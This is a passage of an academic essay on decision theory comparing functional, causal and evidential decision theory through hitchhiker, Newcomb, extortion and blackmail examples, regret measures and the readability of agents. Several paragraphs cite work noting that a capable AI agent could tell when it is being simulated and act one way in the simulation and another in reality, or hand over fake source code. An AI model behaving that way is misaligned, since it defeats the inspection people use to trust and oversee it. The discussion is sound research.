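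Yudkowsky and Soares think the right comparison is between Fiona's result in this game and Carl's result in the game "act differently from Carl". They don't know of a principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem that is unfair to another, and they don't know whether there always is one. Without such a method, "FDT wins all fair problems" has no exact meaning.

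An evaluator who averages over response rules does not need to solve this problem. The game with Fiona's copy is one more rule, weighted by the share of encounters in which someone plays it, and that share is presumably close to zero. If as many people keep copies of Carl for the same purpose, the two games roughly offset each other. The fine is weighted the same way. Hardly anyone has heard of functional decision theory, let alone fines people for following it, so p is probably far below 0.10 at present.

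One reason not to exclude label-based responses, even to keep the ranking about the quality of decisions, is that people often use labels as evidence of behaviour. Suppose that half the drivers cannot read faces but have heard that FDT agents pay. They stop for known FDT agents and drive past everyone else. FDT agents pay these drivers too, because what drivers hear about FDT agents depends on what FDT agents do. An evaluator who excludes label-based responses removes these drivers along with the fine, and FDT's score falls from 9 to 4.5, even though the drivers care about the label only because of how agents with that label behave.

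Other labels have nothing to do with decision theory. MacAskill imagined a predictor in Newcomb's problem who bases predictions on nationality, because Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* replies that the prediction then doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure, so FDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Similarly, a driver who stops only for Scots wouldn't affect which theory does better, because Scottish agents of either theory would ride to town and keep the fare, and English agents of either theory would stay in the desert.

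Predictions of how well a theory's followers will do should therefore include label-based responses. Someone who wants to judge only the followers' choices can leave out the fine, but should say so. In the example, reporting that FDT leads by 10 − 100p is more informative than reporting either a win that excludes the fine or a single total that does not show the fine separately.

An evaluator who has no idea how large p is can compare worst cases instead of averaging. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple learning agent that does this. When the agent has no grounds for assigning probabilities to some possibilities, it picks the option with the highest expected value in the worst of them. It found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. In a test with this kind of uncertainty,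 its worst-case regret, or shortfall from the best policy, was lower than that of standard learners.

Worst cases are much less help in ranking theories if label-based responses are possible, because the ranking then depends on which prejudices the evaluator thought to include. In the example, p could be anything up to 0.8, so FDT's worst case is 9 − 80 = −71, compared with −1 for CDT. But if someone might instead fine CDT agents just as heavily and as often, CDT's worst case becomes −81 and the order reverses.

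### Learning by trial when others respond

Many agents try things and repeat what works instead of applying a decision theory, so it matters which policies this leads to when others respond. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, the standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the action taken. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a Newcomblike decision process, in which both also depend on the agent's policy. In the paper, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

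Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Engineers might let the car choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and find that careful driving reduces accidents and adds little travel time. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same on both. Once many careful cars are on the road, though, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys then take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of people bullying timid cars in this way. The experiment correctly measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but not the effect of a careful policy that other drivers have learned to expect.

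In a Newcomblike decision process, the other drivers may respond in any way. One could instead model them as players in a game, but game theorists usually assume that each player makes the best reply to the others. Bell and colleagues think the Newcomblike model suits road traffic better, because most people probably do not reason rationally about small chances of a crash. They also think that most real situations are only partly Newcomblike, since most of what happens around a car depends on its actions rather than its policy.

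Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong. In their version, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the opaque box is full with probability q. Taking one box then earns 10q on average, and taking both earns 10q + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 whatever q is. But the policy as a whole earns

q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

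which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which continually estimate what each action earns in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In this problem, such a learner keeps finding that two-boxing earns more, so it two-boxes more often, and the opaque box is full less often. If its behavior converges, it converges to two-boxing, and the learner earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

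A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given how others respond to that policy. Bell and colleagues proved the general result that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. The proof requires that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Ratifiability is close to the standard that Gallow's two-boxer Chloe first proposed, under which people chose well if no alternative would have done better in the situations they faced.

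The same should happen to such a learner in the running examples if it keeps trying each action occasionally and others respond to its probabilities. Each time it reaches town, keeping the fare earns 10 more than paying, so it will pay less and less often, and drivers will stop for it less often too. Each time it receives a threat, paying costs 40 less than refusing, so it will learn to pay and the threats will keep coming. A ranking based on what agents learn from experience would therefore reproduce the after-threat ranking, with real losses.

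The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus, a man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has gone to whichever city he predicts the man will be in. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, Death can predict the man's probabilities but not the outcome of his coin toss. Tossing a fair coin is then the best policy and the only ratifiable one, but learners can still fail to find it. One common type takes the action that currently looks best except for occasional random trials. It can't converge here because it never mixes evenly. Another type chooses more evenly at first and increasingly favors the actions that look better. In a lopsided version, where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, this second type reliably found that policy if it made the shift slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with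 one ratifiable policy in which the second type almost surely never converges.

They proved that some ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. They expect continuity to hold in many realistic cases, because even someone with an agent's source code would often have to estimate its probabilities by running it many times. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose a driver can see a traveller's exact probability of paying, q, and stops only if it is above 90%. A traveller who gets a lift earns 100 − 10q on average. This rises towards 91 as q falls towards 90%, but at exactly 90% the driver doesn't stop, so whatever policy the traveller has, another earns more.

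Alexander and colleagues showed experimentally that ordinary learning programs can do badly in an environment they call Tempting Button. A button appears on a quarter of turns, and the program earns 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns, the environment works out whether the program would push a button if there were one. The program loses 1 if it would and earns 1 if it wouldn't. Always pushing earns an average of −0.5 per turn, and never pushing earns 0.5. Over 100,000 steps, four standard learning programs averaged between −0.50 and −0.24. Pushing always brings an immediate reward, and nothing in the record links pushing to the losses on turns without a button.

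Learners that estimate the value of whole policies avoid this mistake. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually found that such learners settle on the best of the policies they consider.

### Two ways to measure regret

Researchers in online learning, who study repeated choices against an opponent, face the same problem when measuring performance. They usually measure regret, which is how much better some simple alternative would have done. An opponent is called "oblivious" if its moves don't depend on what the player did earlier, and "adaptive" if they can. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that the standard measure of regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent is adaptive.

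External regret, the standard measure, is how much more the player would have earned by making the best single move throughout, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. Arora and colleagues instead proposed policy regret, which makes the same comparison but accounts for how the opponent would have responded to that move.

In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's previous move. In each round, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Against the same recorded moves, always cooperating would have earned 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so the defector has no external regret. But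 a player who actually always cooperated would have earned 300, because the opponent would have cooperated in every round.

| The player's moves | Total earned | Best total against the opponent's recorded moves | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104, by always defecting | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500, by always defecting | 200 | 0 |

The measures give opposite results. Nobody could earn the 500 in the table, because tit-for-tat would have started defecting in the second round. Arora and colleagues describe the baseline in external regret as a peculiar situation in which the opponent reacts to the player's original moves while the player secretly makes different ones. They add that a learner could do well on this measure by provoking the opponent into making every move equally bad, in which case it is "merely learning how to make its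 competitors look bad."

External regret and the after-threat score both hold fixed what others did in response to the agent and vary only what the agent does next. Policy regret resembles the value formula over response rules, with one rule and a short list of alternatives. As used here, that list includes only strategies that make the same move every round, so it omits cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which would earn 302.

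Policy regret is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee that its average policy regret per round will shrink towards zero against every adaptive opponent. Their proof uses an opponent that picks a move the learner has some chance of making in the first round. If the learner makes that move then, the opponent imposes the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does. The learner discovers this only when it can no longer repair its reputation, so an agent facing such opponents has to start with the right policy.

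A learner can cope if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves. In Arora and colleagues' method, the learner repeats each move for a block of rounds and learns only from the block's average. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten, a block of cooperation averages 3 if it follows cooperation and 2.7 if it follows defection. A block of defection averages 1.4 or 1, respectively. Cooperation therefore scores higher in both cases, although defection would score higher in any single round. Learning is slower with this method. For a simple choice among a fixed set of moves, total regret normally grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while policy regret under this method grows roughly with the two-thirds power of that number.

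Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that a player sometimes cannot have both low policy regret and low external regret. In their example, a player who makes the same move three times in a row gets 1/2. A player whose last two moves matched gets 1 for switching, and a player whose last two moves differed gets 0 whatever it does now. Never switching is best and earns 1/2 a round, but in each round the player would have got 1 by switching just then, so its external regret keeps growing. A player can keep external regret low only by earning very little.

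The same paper also shows that the conflict disappears when both players use stable learning methods with low external regret, since both then have low policy regret too. A method is stable if changing the other side's last few moves would change its behavior only a little. Treating the moves of such a gradually adjusting opponent as fixed introduces only a small error. Tit-for-tat is not stable, because one changed move reverses its next reply. An extortionist who drops a target on learning that the target would refuse is not stable either.

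## Working out how much others can see

An extortionist can leave refusers alone only if he can tell who they are. Most of the examples so far assumed perfect foresight, but real extortionists, drivers and employers have to rely on what they can find out. A theory affects which problems its followers face only to the extent that others can predict how those followers will behave. An evaluator who specifies a response rule must therefore also specify what the other agent can observe.

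### What others may know

Another agent can learn the most about a program by having its source code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a researcher who has the code of an AI system that trades on the stock market and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher releases a virus that will crash the market and demands $100 million to stop it, but only if the system would pay. As in the basic extortion case, the researcher threatens CDT systems but not systems that would refuse to pay.

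Access to the code can also expose EDT agents to a trick that fails against CDT agents. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, the system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal, and sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is none and the system would pay, or if there is one and the system would refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the letter. An EDT system pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Its average loss, in millions of dollars, is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2. A CDT system refuses, because paying cannot undo a scandal, and its average loss is 0.004 × 150 = 0.6.

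A record of past conduct is less revealing, because it covers only situations that have already come up. Someone who has never been threatened has no record of paying or refusing. But a CDT agent can build a record on purpose. In the running example, refusing costs 40 more than paying. If later extortionists hear of the refusal and stay away, the agent saves 10 for each threat they would have made, so refusing is better overall if it prevents more than four threats. A CDT agent that expects this will refuse, because its refusal causes the later savings. Good public records therefore narrow the gap between CDT and FDT for agents who often face the same kind of threat.

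Others may have only an impression of the agent, from a face, a voice or a manner of negotiating. Or they may know nothing about the individual, as when a criminal sends the same demand to thousands of strangers and knows only roughly how many people in the population pay.

### How accurate an impression has to be

Suppose half the population would refuse to pay. A threatener reads each person correctly with probability a, and threatens those who look like payers. He threatens refusers when he misreads them, so they lose 50(1 − a) on average. He threatens payers when he reads them correctly, so they lose 10a on average. Refusing is better when 50(1 − a) is less than 10a, which means a must exceed 5/6, or about 83%.

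| Accuracy | Refusers' average loss | Payers' average loss | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | payers |
| 5/6 | 8.3 | 8.3 | neither |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | refusers |

A threatener who predicts correctly 80% of the time is not accurate enough to make refusing worthwhile. An FDT agent that knew the threatener's accuracy would therefore pay at 80% and refuse at 90%. At 80% it would do as well as a CDT agent, and it would do worse only if it overestimated the threatener's accuracy.

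The same condition can be put as a ratio. A carried-out threat costs five times as much as the ransom, so refusers do better if they receive threats less than a fifth as often as payers do. That is a safer thing to measure than the percentage of correct readings. Where 90% of people pay, a threatener who assumes that everybody pays is right 90% of the time, yet he threatens refusers just as often as payers. (Some threateners ignore what they see, and being readable is no protection against them.)

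Other problems need less accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their program will cooperate with them. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers do whatever they expect the program to do, the program gets an average of 1.8 by cooperating and 1.2 by defecting.

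| Problem | Policy that depends on being read | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, $1,000,000 and $1,000 | one-boxing | above 50.05% |
| Hitchhiker, rescue worth 100 and fare of 10 | paying the fare | above 52.6% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above | cooperating | above 75% |
| Extortion, ransom of 10 and harm of 50 | refusing | above 83.3% |

Travellers benefit from being honest even when drivers are barely better than chance at spotting honest travellers, because a rescue is worth so much more than the fare. This doesn't imply that they would benefit from refusing extortion among the same people.

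### When nobody can tell individuals apart

Now suppose that the threatener can't read individuals at all, and knows only that a share q of the population refuses. Making a threat costs him 1, and a refusal costs him another 2, since he then has to carry the threat out. His average gain from threatening a random person is

10(1 − q) − 1 − 2q = 9 − 12q

which is positive while q is below 0.75. Below that share he threatens everyone, and above it he threatens no one.

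| Share who refuse | Payers' loss | Refusers' loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| 70% | 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| everyone | – | 0 | 0 |

Within any one population, payers do better than refusers when there are threats and equally well when there are none, so comparing individuals within a population never favours refusing. But if everyone refuses, nobody loses anything, whereas if everyone pays, each person loses 10. Sjölander's measure, how well people would do on average if everyone followed a theory, therefore favours refusing.

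Both rankings are correct. Refusing deters the threatener, but everyone shares the benefit, while the refuser alone bears the loss. In a large population, nobody gains by switching to refusal except someone whose switch raises the share of refusers above 75%. A partial change makes things worse, since the average loss climbs from 10 to nearly 40 before dropping to zero when the share passes that threshold. Someone advising a single person should tell them to pay, and someone setting a rule for everybody should forbid paying, provided the rule will bring the share of refusers above the threshold.

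Whether an FDT agent pays here depends on how many others reason as it does. If FDT agents make up 80% of the population and know it, the output of their shared procedure determines whether threats are profitable, so they refuse. If they make up 20% and everyone else pays, each would lose another 40 by refusing and deter nobody, so they pay.

The make-up of the population still matters when the threatener can read people fairly well. Suppose he has the same costs and judges each person correctly 90% of the time. It is worth threatening anyone with more than a 25% chance of paying, and that chance depends on how the person looks to him and how common payers are.

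| Share who refuse | Whom he threatens | Refusers' average loss | Payers' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 25% | everyone | 50 | 10 |
| 25% to about 96% | those who look like payers | 5 | 9 |
| above about 96% | no one | 0 | 0 |

The accuracy threshold of 5/6 thus holds only where refusers are already fairly common. When they are rare, most people who look like refusers are payers he has misread, so he threatens everyone, including those who look like refusers. If one person in a hundred refuses, he has to be right more than 99.6% of the time before he gains by sparing those who look like refusers.

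An argument by the philosopher David Gauthier has a similar dependence. He held that it is rational to become someone who cooperates with fellow cooperators, because others can partly see what sort of person one is. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may apply only to a single actor who joins a population of people following simple rules. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, the newcomer can't treat those dispositions as fixed.

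How the errors arise also matters. Suppose the threatener sees 90% of people perfectly and knows nothing about the other 10%. A lone refuser among payers then gets a threat only one time in ten and loses 5 on average, while everyone else loses 10. If the threatener instead had a 90% accurate impression of everybody, the same refuser would lose 50. In *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, Pardo (2017) reports a related contrast in models where preferences evolve. Earlier work had found that evolution can upset a strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing strategy alone, if players occasionally see each other's preferences perfectly. Pardo shows that almost uninformative signals never upset such an equilibrium, however often players receive them.

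### As predictors get better

MacAskill objected that as the predictor in Newcomb's problem becomes more sophisticated, FDT's advice must at some point switch abruptly from two-boxing to one-boxing. The best choice does switch, and it can also switch back to two-boxing.

MacAskill's predictor, who bases predictions on nationality, is at the bottom of the scale, and the agent should take both boxes. The agent should also take both boxes if the predictor relies on a gene, even one that accompanies two-boxing 99.9% of the time. The thresholds above therefore apply only if a different policy would have given others a different impression of the agent.

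The next predictor is a shrewd person who relies on gut feeling. The agent would like this person to understand that it will one-box if they are sharp enough to notice, and two-box otherwise. Although this is hard to convey to a stranger, with the usual prizes the agent should give up and take both boxes only if the person picks up almost nothing about how it decides. Giving up is more plausible when the prizes are closer in size.

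If the predictor can simulate the agent's decision procedure, the agent should one-box. But a more capable agent might tell whether it was in the simulation. It could then one-box in the simulation, two-box in reality, and collect $1,001,000. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) list this among the limits of simulation as a basis for trust in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*. They expect that as AI agents grow more capable, it will become harder to keep them from noticing the difference. An agent can also hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

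These switches answer MacAskill's objection, at least for someone who judges policies by their results, because the best policy changes when the forecast starts or stops depending on what the agent would do. An evaluator therefore has to know how capable the predictor is compared with the agent. A predictor that accurately predicts today's agents may fail to predict their successors.

### Decisions that leak out

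Predictors predict an agent's choice before she makes it, but people can also reveal their plans while they are deciding. Game theorists usually assume that players are "opaque", meaning that if one changes her plan, the others don't change theirs. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption. A translucent player believes that if she switched to another strategy, the others might notice and switch too. She need not believe they can see her whole plan, as they could if everyone's program were public.

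In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and thinks a decision to sue will leak with probability ε, in which case the other firm will sue as well. If the other firm would otherwise hold back, suing is worth r − εp and holding back is worth nothing. Holding back is therefore rational when εp is greater than r. If being sued costs twenty times what suing brings in, a leak probability of just over 5% is enough.

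CDT agents would keep the peace here too. The leak is an effect of the decision, so they take its consequences into account when deciding. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor has filled the box before the agent chooses. An evaluator who finds that people can read an agent should therefore check whether they react to signs of a decision it has just made or to a settled disposition it had before the decision arose. In the first case, CDT agents can gain as much as FDT agents. In the second, a CDT agent has no reason to act on that disposition when the time comes.

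Translucency alone does not determine what players will do. Halpern and Pass worked out which strategies remain possible if every player is rational and expects the others to stay rational whatever that player does. They eliminate a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some other strategy, then repeat the test on the remaining strategies. In the dispute between the firms, both suing and holding back remain possible, so the outcome depends on what each firm believes about leaks.

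*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) applies the idea to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can pay c to give the other b. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and defect as well. Cooperating earns her βb − c on average and defecting earns (1 − α)βb, so cooperating is rational when αβb is at least c. If the other is less likely to cooperate, she has less to lose by being noticed, so α must be higher. With b = 3 and c = 1, α must be at least one third if the other is otherwise certain to cooperate, and at least two thirds if the other would cooperate only half the time.

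Capraro and Halpern use this to explain why people often cooperate with anonymous strangers in experiments, where the other player can't detect their choice. They suggest that people bring along beliefs from everyday life, where others often can detect it, although these beliefs are arguably out of place in a laboratory. That may well explain the behaviour, but it gives an evaluator no reason to credit cooperators with a benefit, because in the experiment they pay c and the other player's choice stays the same. A ranking should use the real chance of detection, which may be far from what the agents believe.

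### The costs of being readable and the gains from faking

Being readable can hurt an agent as well as help it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can pay to simulate another and learn exactly what it will do. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this can't help the player being simulated. In other games, it can hurt both players. In one example, two people could each gain 100 from a joint business. One of them would then protect her savings with a four-letter password. If her partner can simulate her cheaply, he will learn the password and take the money. She foresees this and turns the business down, so neither gains anything.

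If lack of trust is the only obstacle, being readable can help both sides. In another example, Alice is considering an AI assistant that would earn her and its maker, Bobble, $25,000 each. Bobble could instead program the assistant to steal $150,000, including $100,000 of her savings. If Alice can't inspect the assistant, she expects theft and walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to inspect it by simulating it, there is also an equilibrium in which she inspects it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. If the inspection cost half as much, Bobble would cheat half as often, but Alice would inspect no more often.

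This benefit can vanish if the reader sees only the probabilities of an agent's actions. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot that asks Alice for a loan of $100,000. An honest deal earns each side $20,000, and reading the robot's probabilities costs her $2,000. If the robot were certain to be honest, its owner could lower the probability of honesty to 99% and she would still lend. He could keep lowering it to just over 83%, where lending is barely worthwhile for her. Her gain would then be too small to cover the cost of reading, so she doesn't read, and without reading she doesn't lend.

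They prove that reading probabilities never helps in games where the agent being read acts after seeing what the reader did. The hitchhiker problem has this order, since the traveller decides whether to pay after seeing that the driver has stopped. Reading can help if the reader has an intermediate option. For example, if Alice can secretly lend on safer but less profitable terms, the robot has to stay honest about 88% of the time to keep her from switching to them. Both sides can then profit as long as reading is cheap. Seeing only probabilities also has an advantage in the password case, because the reader learns that the password is random but cannot steal it.

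How much others can see is therefore partly up to the agent. The robot's owner might obscure its design when dealing with an adversary, or help pay for the inspection when he wants someone's trust. In the extortion case, a refuser wants the threatener to see clearly and a payer wants him not to. An evaluator who measures visibility once and applies it to both groups may overlook this difference. (When both sides can read each other's code, each one's best policy also depends on how the other reads and responds.)

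Visible honesty is an asset where being a bad liar can win trust. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) points out that a blush may be embarrassing when it reveals a lie, but being known as a blusher can be a great advantage. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objected to Gauthier that it would be better still to look honest and cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to get away with it.

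Parfit answered with a case in which nobody can fake a disposition. Two people are alone on an island, and one tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The victim's only escape is to become someone who really ignores threats, and for a while this works. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. As with the hitchhiker's promise, Parfit thinks it may have been rational to acquire the disposition but would be irrational to act on it, which here means dying rather than giving up a coconut.

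Faking is very profitable if it works. When the threatener is right 90% of the time and half the population refuses, a payer who looks just like a refuser is threatened one time in ten and loses 1 on average, compared with 5 for a real refuser and 9 for an open payer. But as more payers fake, looking like a refuser becomes weaker evidence of refusing. Once more than one payer in four is faking, over a quarter of the people who look like refusers would pay, and threatening all of them becomes profitable. The fakers then lose 10, as they would without the disguise, but the real refusers lose 50.

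Faking may also take effort or skill. Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences* models a population in which cleverer individuals can sometimes deceive less clever ones about their preferences and intentions, but being cleverer lowers their own payoff. In the extortion example, a payer saves 8 per encounter by passing as a refuser, so the disguise is worthwhile if it costs less than 8 per encounter and not too many others are using it.

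## Testing whether refusing extortion pays

An agent that refuses to pay extortionists does well if they leave it alone but badly if they threaten it anyway, so refusing is the better policy only if such threats are rare. How rare depends on the size of the ransom and the harm, and is easy to calculate for mechanical blackmail, a case from the FDT paper.

### Mechanical blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program to publish it, and publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program notifies the victim by letter and publishes the information unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop it herself. She wants the money but fears incriminating herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares begin by assuming that her predictions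 are perfect.

A CDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because it already knows that the program is running and refusing would be evidence only that it is about to lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer can follow this reasoning, so she starts the program, and each agent loses $1,000.

An FDT agent compares two worlds. In one, its procedure yields "pay", the blackmailer has foreseen this and started the program, and the agent loses $1,000. In the other, its procedure yields "refuse", the blackmailer has foreseen this and not started the program, and the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses, and the blackmailer never sends it a letter.

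Schwarz objects that an agent reasoning this way judges refusing by imagining a world where no letter comes, so there is nothing for it to refuse. The agent may also have to suppose that its procedure gives a result it does not give, which is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Schwarz points out that nobody has a good account of what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem. An evaluator can avoid this difficulty by separately adding up the losses of agents that actually pay and agents that actually refuse.

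### The refusal threshold

Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes misjudges people. Let R be the ransom, D the damage from a carried-out threat, and e the probability that a refuser receives a threat. If payers always receive one, then

payers' average loss = R

refusers' average loss = e × D

and refusing is better when e is below R ÷ D. In mechanical blackmail this threshold is 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.1%. With the earlier ransom of 10 and harm of 50, it is the one in five already found, or 20%. (If threateners overlook some payers, the threshold is R ÷ D times the share of payers who do receive threats.)

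Yudkowsky and Soares try two error rates. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses. They add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. But at that lower rate, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so the agent should still refuse. They appear to have meant 0.11%, at which refusing would cost $1,100 on average.

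Refusing can be much riskier than paying even when it loses less on average. At an error rate of 0.09%, 900 out of a million refusers lose $1,000,000 each and the others lose nothing, while a million payers lose $1,000 each. Refusers lose $100 less on average. Yudkowsky and Soares use dollars to stand for utility, so in their example the lower average loss makes refusing the better choice. For most people, losing a million dollars would be more than a thousand times as bad as losing a thousand, so the error rate would have to be below some threshold lower than 0.1% for refusing to be better.

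When a blackmailer misjudges an FDT agent and sends it a letter, the agent knows about the mistake and still refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent would not wish to follow CDT just for that day, because if its procedure switched to paying whenever a letter came, blackmailers would foresee this.

The threshold varies widely between cases. In Soares and Fallenstein's example of the researcher with a virus, the crash would cost the researcher and the trading system at least $150 million each. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has a simpler example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

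| Case | Ransom | Harm to the victim | Refusing pays if a refuser's chance of a threat is below | Threatening pays if the chance of payment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| Earlier examples | 10 | 50 | 20% | 25% |
| Alice's button | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% | 33.3% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Refusing is hardest to justify when the ransom is small compared with the harm. Schwarz's example is an extreme case, since the victim can escape ruin by paying $1. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is better than paying only if the chance that a refuser is threatened is below one in a million. Schwarz's blackmailer is extremely reliable, but an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who threatened refusers more often than that. Refusing may look insane in this example partly because even an FDT agent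 would pay any ordinary blackmailer.

The last column shows how sure of payment the threatener has to be. Alice can profit from threatening people who will probably refuse, while the mechanical blackmailer has to be almost certain of payment. That caution protects refusers only if there are enough of them for their refusals to wipe out the profit from payers. Suppose that half of the population refuses and that the blackmailer threatens every payer. The blackmailer then makes a profit only by threatening fewer than 0.1% of refusers, which is also the rate below which refusing pays. But if only one person in a hundred refuses, the blackmailer can threaten nearly 10% of refusers and still make a profit, because so many others pay.

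Yudkowsky and Soares compare always paying with always refusing, but refusing occasionally can be better than either. Suppose an agent refuses at random 0.2% of the time. A blackmailer who knows this expects 0.998 × $1,000 − 0.002 × $1,000,000 from starting the program, an average loss of $1,002, so she leaves the agent alone. If she starts it anyway by mistake, the agent loses $2,998 on average, compared with $1,000,000 for an agent that always refuses. This policy beats always paying as long as she makes that mistake less than a third of the time. However, it works only if she can distinguish a 0.2% chance of refusal from none. Refusing occasionally also gains much less when refusals cost the threatener little. With the earlier figures, an agent has to refuse more than three quarters of the time to make threats unprofitable.

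### Threateners who do not care who will pay

Poor information is one reason refusers receive threats. Another is that some threateners are unresponsive, meaning they make threats whether or not they expect payment. A criminal's software may send the same demand to every address it finds. A spiteful person may enjoy doing harm, so he loses nothing when a victim refuses. Others may try to frighten people who might pay by carrying out threats against people who never will.

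Let s be the share of threateners who are unresponsive, and m the share of refusers whom the responsive ones threaten by mistake. Then

e = s + (1 − s) × m

If both are 10%, e is 19%, just under the 20% threshold in the earlier examples. Refusers then lose 9.5 on average, while payers lose 10. If s rises to 15%, e is 23.5%, refusers lose 11.75 on average, and paying is better. Estimating s requires data on real extortion.

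A defender of FDT can reply that the theory recommends refusing only when refusal can prevent threats. Some threateners are unresponsive, meaning they would make the threat whatever the agent's decision procedure output. If an FDT agent can tell the two kinds apart, it pays the unresponsive ones and refuses the others. If 10% are unresponsive and the rest make no mistakes, this policy loses 1 per threatener on average, compared with 5 for refusing everyone and 10 for paying everyone.

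This reply is correct, but it gives responsive threateners a reason to imitate unresponsive ones or to become unresponsive themselves. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that even updateless agents have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's. A threatener who commits first to ignoring refusals does this. An agent that cannot tell genuinely unresponsive threateners from imitators has to treat them alike and go back to comparing e with the threshold.

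A more awkward case for FDT is an extortionist who threatens only FDT agents, because he enjoys making them look foolish, and who is as happy to carry out a threat as to collect the ransom. An FDT agent that recognises this pays him and loses 10, while one that mistakes him for an ordinary extortionist refuses and loses 50. He never threatens CDT or EDT agents, so they do better than FDT agents when he is around.

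As with the fine for following FDT, how much this matters to the ranking depends on how common such people are. A defender of FDT can also argue that whether to pay him depends on how he came by his tastes. If he cultivated them in the hope that FDT agents would then have to pay him, refusing people like him removes the reason to become one, so he does respond to refusal, but at an earlier stage. If he would have had the same tastes anyway, the agent should pay.

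### Taking money from EDT and CDT agents

People can also build situations in which followers of the other theories lose. One is XOR blackmail, a domestic version of the scandal letter that Soares and Fallenstein used against EDT. It is named after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does. If the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay, or if it has termites and she will not, the predictor sends her a letter that explains this rule and asks for $1,000.

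Suppose the chance of termites is 1%.

| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
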